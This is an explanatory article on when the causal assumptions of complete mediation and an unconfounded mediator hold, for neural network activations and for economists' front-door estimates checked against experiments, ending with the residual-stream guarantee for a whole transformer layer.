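# How often causal graph assumptions about neural network internals survive empirical checking

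## What do complete mediation and an unconfounded mediator mean?

Complete mediation and an unconfounded mediator are two assumptions about how a cause produces an outcome. A mediator is a variable that passes on some or all of a cause's effect. For example, if a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator. Mediation is complete when the cause affects the outcome only through the mediator. The mediator is unconfounded when it shares no uncontrolled common cause with either the cause or the outcome. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists use the two assumptions together to estimate causal effects from observational data.

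Researchers who study neural networks have borrowed the same ideas. A language model turns a prompt into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers who explain, steer or attack such models often treat one activation as the mediator between prompt and output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the popularity of this approach to 2020, when Vig and colleagues proposed a way to score neurons and other small parts of a network by their causal importance. Testing empirically whether the two assumptions hold inside a network requires some vocabulary from causal inference and network architecture.

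### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (Huber, 2024) uses education (X) and earnings (Y) as an example. People with more schooling earn more, but family background (U) affects both schooling and earnings. This makes U a confounder, a common cause of X and Y. The graph connects X and Y through the direct arrow X → Y and through the path X ← U → Y. The second is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into X. It produces a correlation between schooling and earnings even if schooling has no effect on earnings.

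Controlling for U means comparing only people with the same background, which blocks the back-door path if someone recorded that background. Controlling for more variables is not always better. If two variables both affect a third, looking only at cases that share a value of the third creates a new association between the first two.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, writes it with the do-operator. P(Y | X=x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X=x)) is the distribution of Y if someone set X to x in every case. On the graph, do(X=x) erases all arrows into X, which also removes the back-door paths. In a randomised experiment, random assignment physically replaces the usual causes of X. Without an experiment, a researcher must rely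 on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for data to determine a causal quantity.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of X on Y is the change in Y when someone switches X from one value to another and lets everything downstream respond. Splitting it into a part that runs through a mediator and a part that does not turns out to be harder than it looks. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, works through the case of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. Several quantities are then of interest:

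- The controlled direct effect compares patients with and without the drug while everybody takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin.
- The natural direct effect gives patients the drug but holds each one's aspirin at the level that patient would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin that patient would have taken with it.

A controlled indirect effect does not exist, because there is no variable one could hold constant to shut off the direct arrow.

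The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. For example, a drug might work only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient might take aspirin only when given the drug. If the treated patient recovers fully, the total effect is a full recovery. But the natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is zero if aspirin does nothing without the drug. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of going from untreated to treated equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, the direct effect of the reverse change has the same size and opposite sign, so the natural direct and indirect effects do add up to the total. Neural networks are not linear, so a figure for the "share" of an effect that one activation carries deserves some suspicion.

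Complete mediation requires the controlled direct effect to be zero at every value of the mediator, so once M is fixed, changing X does not change Y. A natural direct effect of zero is a weaker finding. In the aspirin patient, the natural direct effect is zero, yet the drug acts directly when aspirin is in the body.

### The front-door criterion

If U is unrecorded, nobody can control for it, and the back-door path from X to Y stays open. Pearl's front-door criterion offers a way around this. It applies when a mediator M sits between cause and outcome and meets three conditions:

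1. M lies on every directed path from X to Y. This is complete mediation, and Huber uses the word "complete" for it.
2. No open back-door path runs from X to M.
3. Holding X fixed blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The second and third conditions make up the assumption of an unconfounded mediator. They do not forbid all outside influences on M. Something unobserved may push M up and down, so long as it does not also affect X or Y and has no connection with the hidden U. When the conditions hold, the effect of X follows from observed data alone:

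$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x')$$

The first term, P(m | x), is how often the mediator equals m among cases where the cause equals x. By condition 2, this is also how often M would equal m if someone set X to x. The inner sum covers the step from M to Y. Among cases where the mediator equals m, it averages the outcomes for each value x′ of the cause, weighting each by P(x′), the frequency of that value in the whole population. Here x′ is only a control variable, separate from the x whose effect is in question. By condition 3, this average is the outcome one would see after setting M to m. The outer sum then runs over all values of the mediator, and by condition 1 the result is the entire effect.

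The textbook example is smoking, with tar deposits in the lungs as the mediator and lung cancer as the outcome. A hidden genetic factor might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. The formula would still give the effect of smoking on cancer if smoking causes cancer only through tar and no hidden factor affects both tar and smoking, or both tar and cancer. Huber, partly following the economist Guido Imbens, lists ways these assumptions can fail. Genes might also influence how readily tar accumulates, a hazardous workplace might increase both tar deposits and cancer risk, and smoking might harm the lungs in some other way. Because such doubts are common, empirical researchers have rarely used the criterion.

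Wu and Robeva (2026) prove in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* that complete mediation is necessary. If a graph has a directed path from X to Y that avoids the mediator, the formula gives a wrong answer for some distribution of the data. In some graphs, the formula remains correct even when either or both of the other conditions fail.

The data must also satisfy positivity, meaning that every combination of values the formula uses must be able to occur. With a yes-or-no cause X, each value of the mediator must occur both when X=0 and when X=1.

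### A worked example

Let a hidden variable U equal 1 with probability 0.5. X equals 1 with probability 0.8 if U=1 and 0.2 if U=0. M equals 1 with probability 0.9 if X=1 and 0.1 if X=0. Y equals 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.4M + 0.4U. The graph has the arrows X → M → Y and the hidden fork X ← U → Y, so all three front-door conditions hold.

We can calculate the true effect of X on Y because we know the rules. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance that M=1 by 0.8, and M=1 adds 0.4 to the chance that Y=1, so the effect is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

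An analyst who sees only X and Y gets a different number. U equals 1 in 80% of cases with X=1, so the chance of Y=1 in those cases is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.78. Among cases with X=0 it is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22. The naive difference is 0.56. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that in additive models like this one, the naive difference equals the true effect plus the weight of U in the outcome times the gap in average U between the two groups. Here the second part is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24, which is the amount by which the naive difference exceeds the true effect.

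Now let the analyst also see M, though still not U. The chance that Y=1 in each combination of M and X is observable:

| | X=0 | X=1 | Average, weighting X=0 and X=1 equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| M=0 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| M=1 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The weights are equal because X is 1 in half of all cases. The last column is the inner sum of the formula. The outer sum gives 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66 for do(X=1), and 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.34 for do(X=0). The difference is 0.32, which is the true effect, and the analyst has found it without observing U. If there were also a direct arrow from X to Y, the formula would miss the direct effect.

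Positivity holds only narrowly in this example, since M=0 with X=1 and M=1 with X=0 each make up 5% of cases. If M were an exact copy of X, neither combination would occur and the formula could not be computed. This is a concern for neural networks, where the prompt fully determines the activations.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one piece at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the designs of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

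A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then turns the token at each numbered position into a vector, a list of numbers. Most later work describes what happens next using a picture introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each position has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream's width ranges from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

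Each layer normally contains an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies these by a second matrix to produce the vector that it adds back to the stream.

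The word "adds" matters a good deal for mediation. A block does not replace the stream. Its input skips past it unchanged, along what engineers call a skip connection, and joins the block's output on the other side:

stream after the block = stream before the block + output of the block

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the logits as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP block, and one for the original token vector. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each block. It also counts only the direct contribution of each part. A head in layer 3 may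 also affect the logits indirectly, through a head in layer 10 that uses its output.

Ferrando and colleagues list the routes through a simplified model with two layers and one attention head per layer, leaving out the attention weights. Information can get from the token vector to the logits in four ways: past both heads, through the first only, through the second only, or through the first and then the second. If the first head is the proposed mediator, two of these routes pass through it. The other two form its bypass, which from here on means all routes from prompt to output that go around the component being studied.

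A component is any part of the network that a researcher can change separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. Mueller and colleagues point out that heads and neurons are already there in the model, whereas finding a direction requires an extra tool, such as a trained classifier. They say the network's whole computation can serve as a causal graph in which every component is a possible mediator. That graph is too large to be informative, so researchers draw a smaller one and claim that it keeps what matters.

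### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means replacing a component's activation in order to remove its contribution. It resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, in which damage to a brain region shows what the region was for. Researchers use three main kinds of replacement:

- **Zero ablation** puts in zeros.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average activation over a dataset.
- **Resampling ablation** puts in the activation that the component had on some other prompt.

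The choice of replacement value affects the result. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zero ablation takes the network outside its normal range of states. Replacing activations with their average can do this too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the circle's centre, a value the pair never takes. A drop in performance after such an ablation may show that the component mattered, or only that the rest of the network received values outside its normal range. Resampling inserts a value the component does produce, though its combination with the rest of the current prompt can still be unusual.

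Activation patching is more targeted. It copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces the activation of, say, one MLP layer with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries some of the information about which landmark the prompt names. Because both prompts are English sentences about the location of a building, the patch cannot detect components that handle the language or the type of question.

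Patching runs in two directions. Call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest clean, and the altered prompt corrupted. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and shows whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and shows whether the behaviour returns. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual score for denoising:

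$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term measures behaviour, for instance as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". If that difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 75%.

If mediation is complete, denoising the mediator should recover 100% of the behaviour, and noising it should reduce the behaviour to what the corrupted prompt gives. Two toy cases from Heimersheim and Nanda show that testing only one direction is not enough.

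In one example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron fires when both words are present. The neuron passes both the noising and denoising tests, but the head passes only the first. Noising the head destroys the behaviour entirely, which looks like complete mediation. But denoising it restores nothing when the corrupted prompt consists of random words, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", which reaches it without passing through the head.

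In the second case, either of two components is sufficient for the behaviour. Denoising one of them gives full recovery, which again looks like complete mediation, but noising the same one changes nothing because the other still produces the behaviour. In both cases, part of the effect bypasses the patched component, and only the second direction of patching reveals this.

Ordinary patching lets the copied value influence everything downstream, whereas path patching lets it reach only one chosen later component. Researchers can therefore use path patching to separate A's effect through B from its direct effect on the output.

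### Why a network differs from a population

Researchers can't make most of these comparisons in a study of people. Measuring the drug's natural direct effect requires knowing how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the drug. Pearl, citing the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, notes that finding this out would mean testing the same patient under both conditions. Researchers also can't set the tar in a smoker's lungs to a chosen level. They therefore use background knowledge to argue that mediation is complete and the mediator is unconfounded.

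These obstacles don't arise in a neural network. Researchers can run the same prompt any number of times and can inspect or directly change any activation. Asiaee describes the model as a deterministic causal system, in which a given input and intervention always produce the same activations and output. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, and conclude that claims about a network's internal structure can be held to the strictest experimental standards.

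Both assumptions can therefore be tested. To test complete mediation, a researcher holds the activation at its value from one prompt, switches to the other prompt, and checks whether the output still changes. Any change came through a path that bypasses the activation. Geiger and colleagues express the same idea as an equation. A set of neurons completely mediates a change of input when its indirect effect equals the total effect. Their definition covers one change between two particular inputs, so success on one pair of prompts is weak evidence about another pair. The Nobel head, for example, would satisfy the definition for the change from random words to "Nobel Peace".

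The assumption of an unconfounded mediator fails if a hidden common cause, some other property of the prompt such as its topic or tone, affects the activation and also affects the output by a path that bypasses the activation. The test is to predict from ordinary runs how the output should change with the activation, then set the activation directly and compare. A mismatch counts against the assumption, unless the model would never have produced the inserted value by itself.

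## How have economists tested such assumptions against experiments?

Since the 1980s, economists have compared predictions from ordinary data with the results of interventions. In a within-study comparison, researchers take an experiment whose result they trust, set aside its randomised control group, and estimate the same effect with a method that does not need randomisation. The gap between this estimate and the experimental result measures the method's error, and a large gap is evidence against the method's identification assumptions. The test for activations described above has the same design. The best-known example in economics concerns job training.

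### LaLonde's test

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration gave people with very poor job prospects counselling and a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. It served women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. The organisers admitted qualified applicants at random, so comparing the later earnings of those admitted with the earnings of those turned away gives the programme's effect. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, calculated that the programme raised yearly earnings after training by $851 for women and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars.

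He then asked what an economist without the control group would have concluded. In its place he put people from two national sources, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and a version of the Current Population Survey matched to Social Security records (CPS). These people were much better off. In 1975, before the training, men in the experiment earned about $3,000 a year, against $19,000 in the PSID sample and $14,000 in the CPS sample. LaLonde tried to remove the difference with the statistical adjustments that economists used at the time. For men, the estimated effects were:

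| Comparison group | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference in earnings growth | Adjusted for all recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID sample | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| CPS sample | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |

The choice of method makes little difference when trainees are compared with the experiment's real control group. When survey samples replace that group, the same programme appears to lower trainees' earnings by thousands of dollars a year or raise them by $1,714, depending on the method. Each adjustment assumes, in some form, that no uncontrolled common cause links participation with later earnings. The front-door criterion requires the same kind of assumption about the mediator.

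Economists can look for bad estimates without an experiment by applying the same method to earnings from before the training, when the true effect must be zero. LaLonde's results for women show that this check can reject an accurate estimate and pass a bad one. When he compared the trainees with PSID women who had received welfare in 1975, the adjusted estimate was $870, only $19 from the experimental benchmark. But the same method also produced an "effect" of about −$1,500 on 1975 earnings, so a careful economist would have rejected the estimate. When he narrowed the comparison group to women who were also out of work in 1976, the difference in 1975 earnings nearly disappeared, but the estimated effect of training was $2,915, more than three times the benchmark. That group had only 118 women, but the estimate's standard error was $543, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

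### The dispute over LaLonde's data

The economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba challenged this verdict in 1999. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 185 trainees and 260 controls and gave an experimental benchmark of $1,794. They then estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of being in the programme given their recorded characteristics, and compared trainees with survey respondents who had similar scores. This excluded most respondents, who had steady and better-paid work. The resulting estimates were close to the benchmark. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reviews the argument that followed and reanalyses the data.

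Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd objected that Dehejia and Wahba's success did not carry over to other samples from the same experiment. Dehejia and Wahba's sample contained only 62% of LaLonde's male trainees. When Imbens and Xu applied modern methods to the full male sample, the estimates mostly agreed with one another but not with the experiment, and most were negative.

Imbens and Xu separate two questions that the earlier dispute had treated as one. The first is whether the data have what they call overlap, meaning that for every trainee, the comparison group includes someone of the same kind. If all unmarried 20-year-olds with no recent earnings are trainees, a method can estimate what they would earn without training only by extrapolating from people who differ from them. Overlap plays the same role here as positivity does in the front-door formula.

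Researchers can check overlap and often improve it by discarding people without a counterpart in the other group. In the CPS comparison, Imbens and Xu cut the sample to 164 trainees and 164 matched respondents. Before trimming or adjustment, the difference in earnings was −$8,497. After trimming, the adjusted estimates from a range of methods centred on the experimental benchmark for the same trainees, $1,911. In the PSID comparison, trimming left 80 people in each group. Every estimate was negative, compared with a benchmark of $306, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

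The other question is whether hidden common causes remain among comparable people. No test can settle this directly, but a placebo test, which estimates the treatment's "effect" on something it could not have affected, can give evidence. LaLonde used 1975 earnings for this, and Imbens and Xu repeated his test with 1974 earnings among the control variables. In the experimental data the placebo effect was close to zero. In the survey comparisons every method gave a large negative effect, even in the CPS sample that had reproduced the benchmark well.

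So the best-known success of these methods fails a test of its main assumption. The match may be partly due to errors that cancelled out. Imbens and Xu also estimated how the effect varied with trainees' characteristics. These estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the untrimmed CPS sample, even though the average from that sample was about right. Trimming narrowed this range, but effects for particular kinds of people remained harder to estimate accurately than the average.

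Imbens and Xu answer LaLonde's question by saying that non-experimental methods sometimes succeed. Their example is a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which recorded earnings for six years before the win. The size of the prize was not perfectly random, since some people bought more tickets and some did not answer the survey. But the data passed the placebo tests, and Imbens and Xu consider the estimates credible. The case of LaLonde's 118 women is a reason for some caution, because it shows that a method can pass a placebo test and still be badly wrong.

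### What the pooled reviews found

A single training programme is weak evidence about a whole class of methods. Glazerman, Levy and Myers (2003), in *Nonexperimental Versus Experimental Estimates of Earnings Impacts*, pooled 12 within-study comparisons of job-training and employment programmes. Four of the studies had concluded that non-experimental methods performed well, four that only some did, and four that they performed badly or had not been shown to perform well.

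The 12 studies contained 1,150 estimates of error. The average error, weighted for sample size and for the number of estimates per sample, was about $1,100 a year in either direction, in 1996 dollars. This is large, given that control group members in many of the studies earned around $10,000 a year, and it is enough to change policy. A gain of about $1,200 a year had justified spending roughly $16,500 per trainee on Job Corps, a federal programme. Glazerman and colleagues calculate that an error of $800 would have made that spending look unjustified.

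Some features of a study went with smaller errors:

| Feature | Average size of error |
|---|---|
| Comparison group from a national dataset | $2,131 |
| Comparison group from the same labour market | $885 |
| Did not use earlier earnings | $1,591 |
| Used earlier earnings | $1,003 |
| Failed a specification test | $2,870 |
| Passed a specification test | $1,103 |

The typical specification test here was a placebo test on outcomes from before the programme. Such tests eliminated the worst methods, but estimates from the methods that passed were still off by more than $1,000 on average. Positive and negative errors largely cancelled across all 12 studies but often did not for a single programme, so averaging many estimates does not reliably remove the error.

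Part of the measured error is noise, because the experimental estimate also has sampling error. If two identical experiments each have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, they will agree on whether it is statistically significant only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A disagreement in significance between an experiment and another method is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that the other method is wrong.

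Another 12 comparisons, published in the decade to 2008 and covering more than job training, were more encouraging. Eight of them reproduced the experimental result:

- In three, the programme had admitted people according to whether they fell above or below a cutoff score, and researchers compared people close to the cutoff.
- In three, researchers matched whole groups, such as schools, on earlier outcomes, with the best results when the groups were near each other.
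- In two, the groups plainly differed, but researchers knew how people had ended up in each.

Two others agreed with the experiment only under some conditions. The last two disagreed with it, and their observational designs were poor. The results probably differ from the job-training record less because of better statistics than because researchers knew more about who received the treatment and why.

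### How each failure biases the front-door formula

Unlike these comparisons, the front-door method needs a mediator, and it can fail if mediation is incomplete or the mediator is confounded. In the worked example from the background section, the front-door formula recovered the true effect of 0.32. Small changes to that example show how each failure affects the estimate.

Suppose first that mediation is incomplete. X now adds 0.1 directly to the chance that Y=1, which becomes 0.1 + 0.4M + 0.4U + 0.1X. The true effect rises to 0.32 + 0.1 = 0.42. An analyst who observes X, M and Y sees these frequencies of Y=1:

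| | X=0 | X=1 | Average, weighting X=0 and X=1 equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| M=0 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| M=1 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The averages rose by 0.05 in both rows, so the gap between them is still 0.40. X still raises the chance of M=1 by 0.8, so the formula still gives 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, which includes none of the direct effect.

If the direct effect is removed and U influences the mediator instead, so that M=1 with probability 0.1 + 0.6X + 0.2U, the true effect is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But U=1 is more common when X=1, so the chance of M=1 is 0.86 among cases with X=1 and 0.14 among cases with X=0. X therefore appears to raise the chance of M=1 by 0.72 instead of 0.6. Among cases with the same X, those with M=1 are also more likely to have U=1, which raises Y, so the apparent effect of M on Y is about 0.51 instead of 0.40. The formula multiplies these two estimates and gives about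 0.36, which is 1.5 times the true effect.

Even so, 0.36 is closer to the truth than 0.53, the naive difference between cases with X=1 and X=0. Bellemare and Bloem (2020), however, found in *The Paper of How* that the front-door estimate can also do worse than the naive one. They simulated a hidden factor that influences cause, mediator and outcome, and gradually strengthened its influence on the mediator. The front-door estimate had less bias than a simple regression of Y on X when that influence was weak, but more once it passed a certain strength.

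Bellemare and Bloem also simulated incomplete mediation. Two mediators each carried half of a total effect of 0.5, and an analyst who knew about only one of them got an estimate of 0.246. They point out that this is a good estimate of the indirect effect through the known mediator, but reporting it as the whole effect would be a mistake.

### Front-door estimates against an experiment

Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, compared the front-door method with an experimental benchmark from the National JTPA Study, another evaluation of job training. The cause is signing up for the programme, the mediator is turning up for the training, and the outcome is earnings at 18 months. Nobody could get the training without signing up. In this situation, and without control variables, the front-door estimate of the effect on those who signed up reduces to:

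$$\text{estimate} = p \times (\text{mean earnings of attenders} - \text{mean earnings of no-shows})$$

Here p is the share of people who turned up. The calculation uses only people who signed up, and it takes the no-shows' earnings as an estimate of what everyone who signed up would have earned otherwise.

Glynn and Kashin derive the bias that results when the front-door conditions fail. Write Y₀ for what a person would have earned without signing up, and D for the average direct effect of signing up on the no-shows. Their formula can then be rearranged as:

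$$\text{bias} = p\,\big(E[Y_0 \mid \text{attended}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{no-show}]\big) - D$$

The first term comes from a confounded mediator, and is positive if diligent people are more likely both to attend and to earn more anyway. The second term, D, comes from incomplete mediation, for example if signing up alone encouraged people to look for work. Among adult men, 42.7% never enrolled after signing up, so p is 0.573. If attenders would have earned $1,000 more than no-shows without the programme, and D were zero, the estimate would be $573 too high. The two terms can also cancel, so an estimate close to the benchmark does not prove that either assumption holds.

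Glynn and Kashin expected the estimate for adult men to be too high, and it was, but it fell within the experiment's 95% confidence interval. For men who had been married, they compared the front-door method with ordinary statistical adjustment, which used eligible people who had not participated. The front-door estimates were closer to the benchmark with every set of control variables they tried. *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, a related paper on the same programme, argues more generally that the front-door formula can be useful even when its assumptions fail, as long as its bias is smaller than that of the other method available.

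Their difference-in-differences version is meant to remove the bias. It subtracts the earnings gap between attenders and no-shows at the start from the gap at 18 months, then multiplies the result by p. This works if the gap would have stayed the same without the programme. The corrected estimate was slightly closer to the benchmark.

As a more cautious alternative, they used men who had never married to estimate the bias for the other men. The programme probably helped the never-married men a little, so subtracting its apparent effect on them removes too much and gives a lower bound. The uncorrected front-door estimate, which they expected to be too high, gives an upper bound. The experimental result lay between the two bounds.

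The same authors also report a case in which the uncorrected front-door method gave implausibly large estimates. They studied whether early in-person voting raised turnout in Florida in 2008, with use of early voting as the mediator. Everyone who votes early has, by definition, voted, whereas some people who don't vote early stay at home. Subtracting the corresponding estimates for people who had previously voted by absentee ballot or on election day reduced the estimates to small positive effects.

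Mediation was also incomplete, because early voting can shorten queues on election day and so affect people who never use it. Glynn and Kashin had to assume that such violations cancelled out in the corrected estimate, and they had no experiment to check this against.

### The search for credible cases

Glynn and Kashin trace the doubts about the front-door conditions to comments by Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin in 1995, when Pearl presented the criterion. Bellemare and Bloem cite Imbens's 2019 paper, *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, for a clear statement of the scepticism. They note that Pearl keeps returning to the example of smoking and tar, and that a convincing empirical application has been hard to find.

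Bellemare and Bloem illustrate the front-door method with two experiments, one of which gave free fertiliser to randomly chosen rice farmers in Mali. About half of these farmers received the full recommended amount and the rest received half that amount. Bellemare and Bloem treat receiving any fertiliser as the cause and the amount as the mediator. The experiment raised the share of farmers using fertiliser by 64 percentage points, and the front-door estimate of this effect was 60 points.

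This is an easier test than the job-training study because random assignment had already removed the hidden common causes that the method is meant to handle. The test also shows what can happen when positivity fails. Every farmer with a mediator value of zero was in the control group, so the amount of fertiliser completely determined whether a farmer counted as treated. When Bellemare and Bloem controlled for treatment in the second step, as the standard procedure requires, the estimate fell from 60 percentage points to 1. They could safely leave out that control only because there was no confounding to remove.

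For a case without random assignment, economists used data on Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in the summer of 2019, described in Bellemare (2020). The cause is a passenger's decision to allow sharing, the mediator is whether a stranger joins the ride, and the outcome is the tip. Stingy passengers may be more likely to allow sharing, but once a passenger has agreed, an algorithm decides whether the ride is shared.

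In *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2021) found that selection accounts for most of the negative association between allowing sharing and tipping. They controlled for the fare and other variables.

The algorithm makes it more believable that the mediator is unconfounded here than when the mediator is tar or attendance at a training course. Complete mediation is harder to defend, since a passenger who agrees to share might tip differently because of a discount or what they expected from the ride, even if no stranger gets in. The 2021 version says that the assumptions "plausibly hold", while *The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) drops "plausibly". Nobody can check the estimate as LaLonde checked his without an experiment that randomly allows or forbids sharing.

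### What can be tested without an experiment

Analysts with data on only X, M and Y can check just one of the front-door conditions, positivity, by seeing which combinations of M and X occur. They cannot check the others because a hidden factor that followed X exactly could produce any pattern of outcomes across those combinations. For instance, the table for the direct effect above also fits a graph with no direct effect and a different hidden factor.

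In *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022), Bhattacharya and Nabi propose testing the front-door model with a fourth variable, an "anchor" that affects the cause but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. Ordinary independence tests do not work here because, in the front-door graph, the anchor Z and the hidden variable U both affect the cause X. Looking only at cases with the same X therefore creates an association between Z and U, and so between Z and the outcome Y.

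A Verma constraint is an independence that appears only after reweighting the data to imitate an intervention. Here the reweighting imitates setting M. If the front-door conditions hold, Z should then have no association with Y.

The worked example can show how this works. Let Z be a coin flip, and let X=1 with probability 0.1 + 0.6U + 0.2Z. Averaged over the coin, this gives the same probabilities for X as before. Now hold M at 1. Within each value of the coin, take the chance that Y=1 for X=0 and for X=1, and average the two according to how often each value of X occurs with that value of the coin:

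| Version of the example | Coin = 0 | Coin = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All front-door conditions hold | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| X also adds 0.1 directly to Y | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| U also affects M | 0.764 | 0.739 |

Both failures produce detectable but small differences in the data. A direct effect of 0.1 produces a difference of 0.02, and an analyst would need thousands of cases to tell that apart from chance.

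Bhattacharya and Nabi show that if the constraint holds between anchor and outcome, it confirms the front-door assumptions, under the usual assumption that hidden effects do not cancel exactly. The test checks the anchor and front-door conditions together, so if the constraint fails, the mediator may not meet the front-door conditions, or the anchor may affect the outcome by some other route.

### What to do when the mediator is confounded

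If one hidden factor affects the cause, the mediator and the outcome, analysts generally cannot calculate the total effect from data on those three variables, however large the sample. If they could measure the factor, they could apply the front-door formula separately at each of its values and average the results. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) shows how two proxies can replace that measurement. A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden factor. If workplace dust affected smoking, tar and cancer, a worker's job title and a dust reading might serve as the two proxies.

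One version of their method starts by finding a function of the first proxy that reproduces the observed outcomes at every value of the second proxy, the cause and the mediator. This step uses only observable quantities. If the proxies are good enough, the function must also reproduce how outcomes depend on the hidden factor. A similar step deals with the mediator, and averaging over the first proxy then gives the effect of the cause.

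The proxies must meet strict conditions. In this version, the second proxy may be associated with the cause and the first with the outcome, but most other connections between the proxies and the variables in the graph are ruled out. The proxies must also satisfy completeness, which roughly means that different values of the hidden factor leave distinguishable traces in the proxy. A dust meter that gave the same reading in every factory would fail this condition. Guo and colleagues say that completeness is untestable and that analysts must defend it using subject knowledge. They test the method on simulated data, where the hidden factor is known.

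## Does a network's architecture guarantee either assumption?

A transformer's architecture guarantees complete mediation when the mediator is the entire residual stream at a single layer, across all token positions. Researchers usually propose much smaller mediators, and the architecture lets information reach the output without passing through them. The architecture also does not guarantee that a mediator is unconfounded, because every activation depends on the same prompt.

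### The guarantee for a whole layer

In a standard transformer, the residual stream is the only channel between layers and between positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out in a formal proposition. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, derive complete mediation from this one layer at a time. Suppose we know the stream at layer ℓ at every position. The attention heads compute everything they need from those states, using fixed matrices and the position numbers. Their outputs plus the old stream give an intermediate state, and the MLP works from that state alone. The result is the stream at layer ℓ+1, and no step went back to the prompt. Repeating the argument up to the last layer gives:

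$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{prompt}) = f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, h_2^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here hₚ is the stream at layer ℓ and position p, t is the number of tokens, and f is a fixed function. The prompt can affect the output only through these t vectors.

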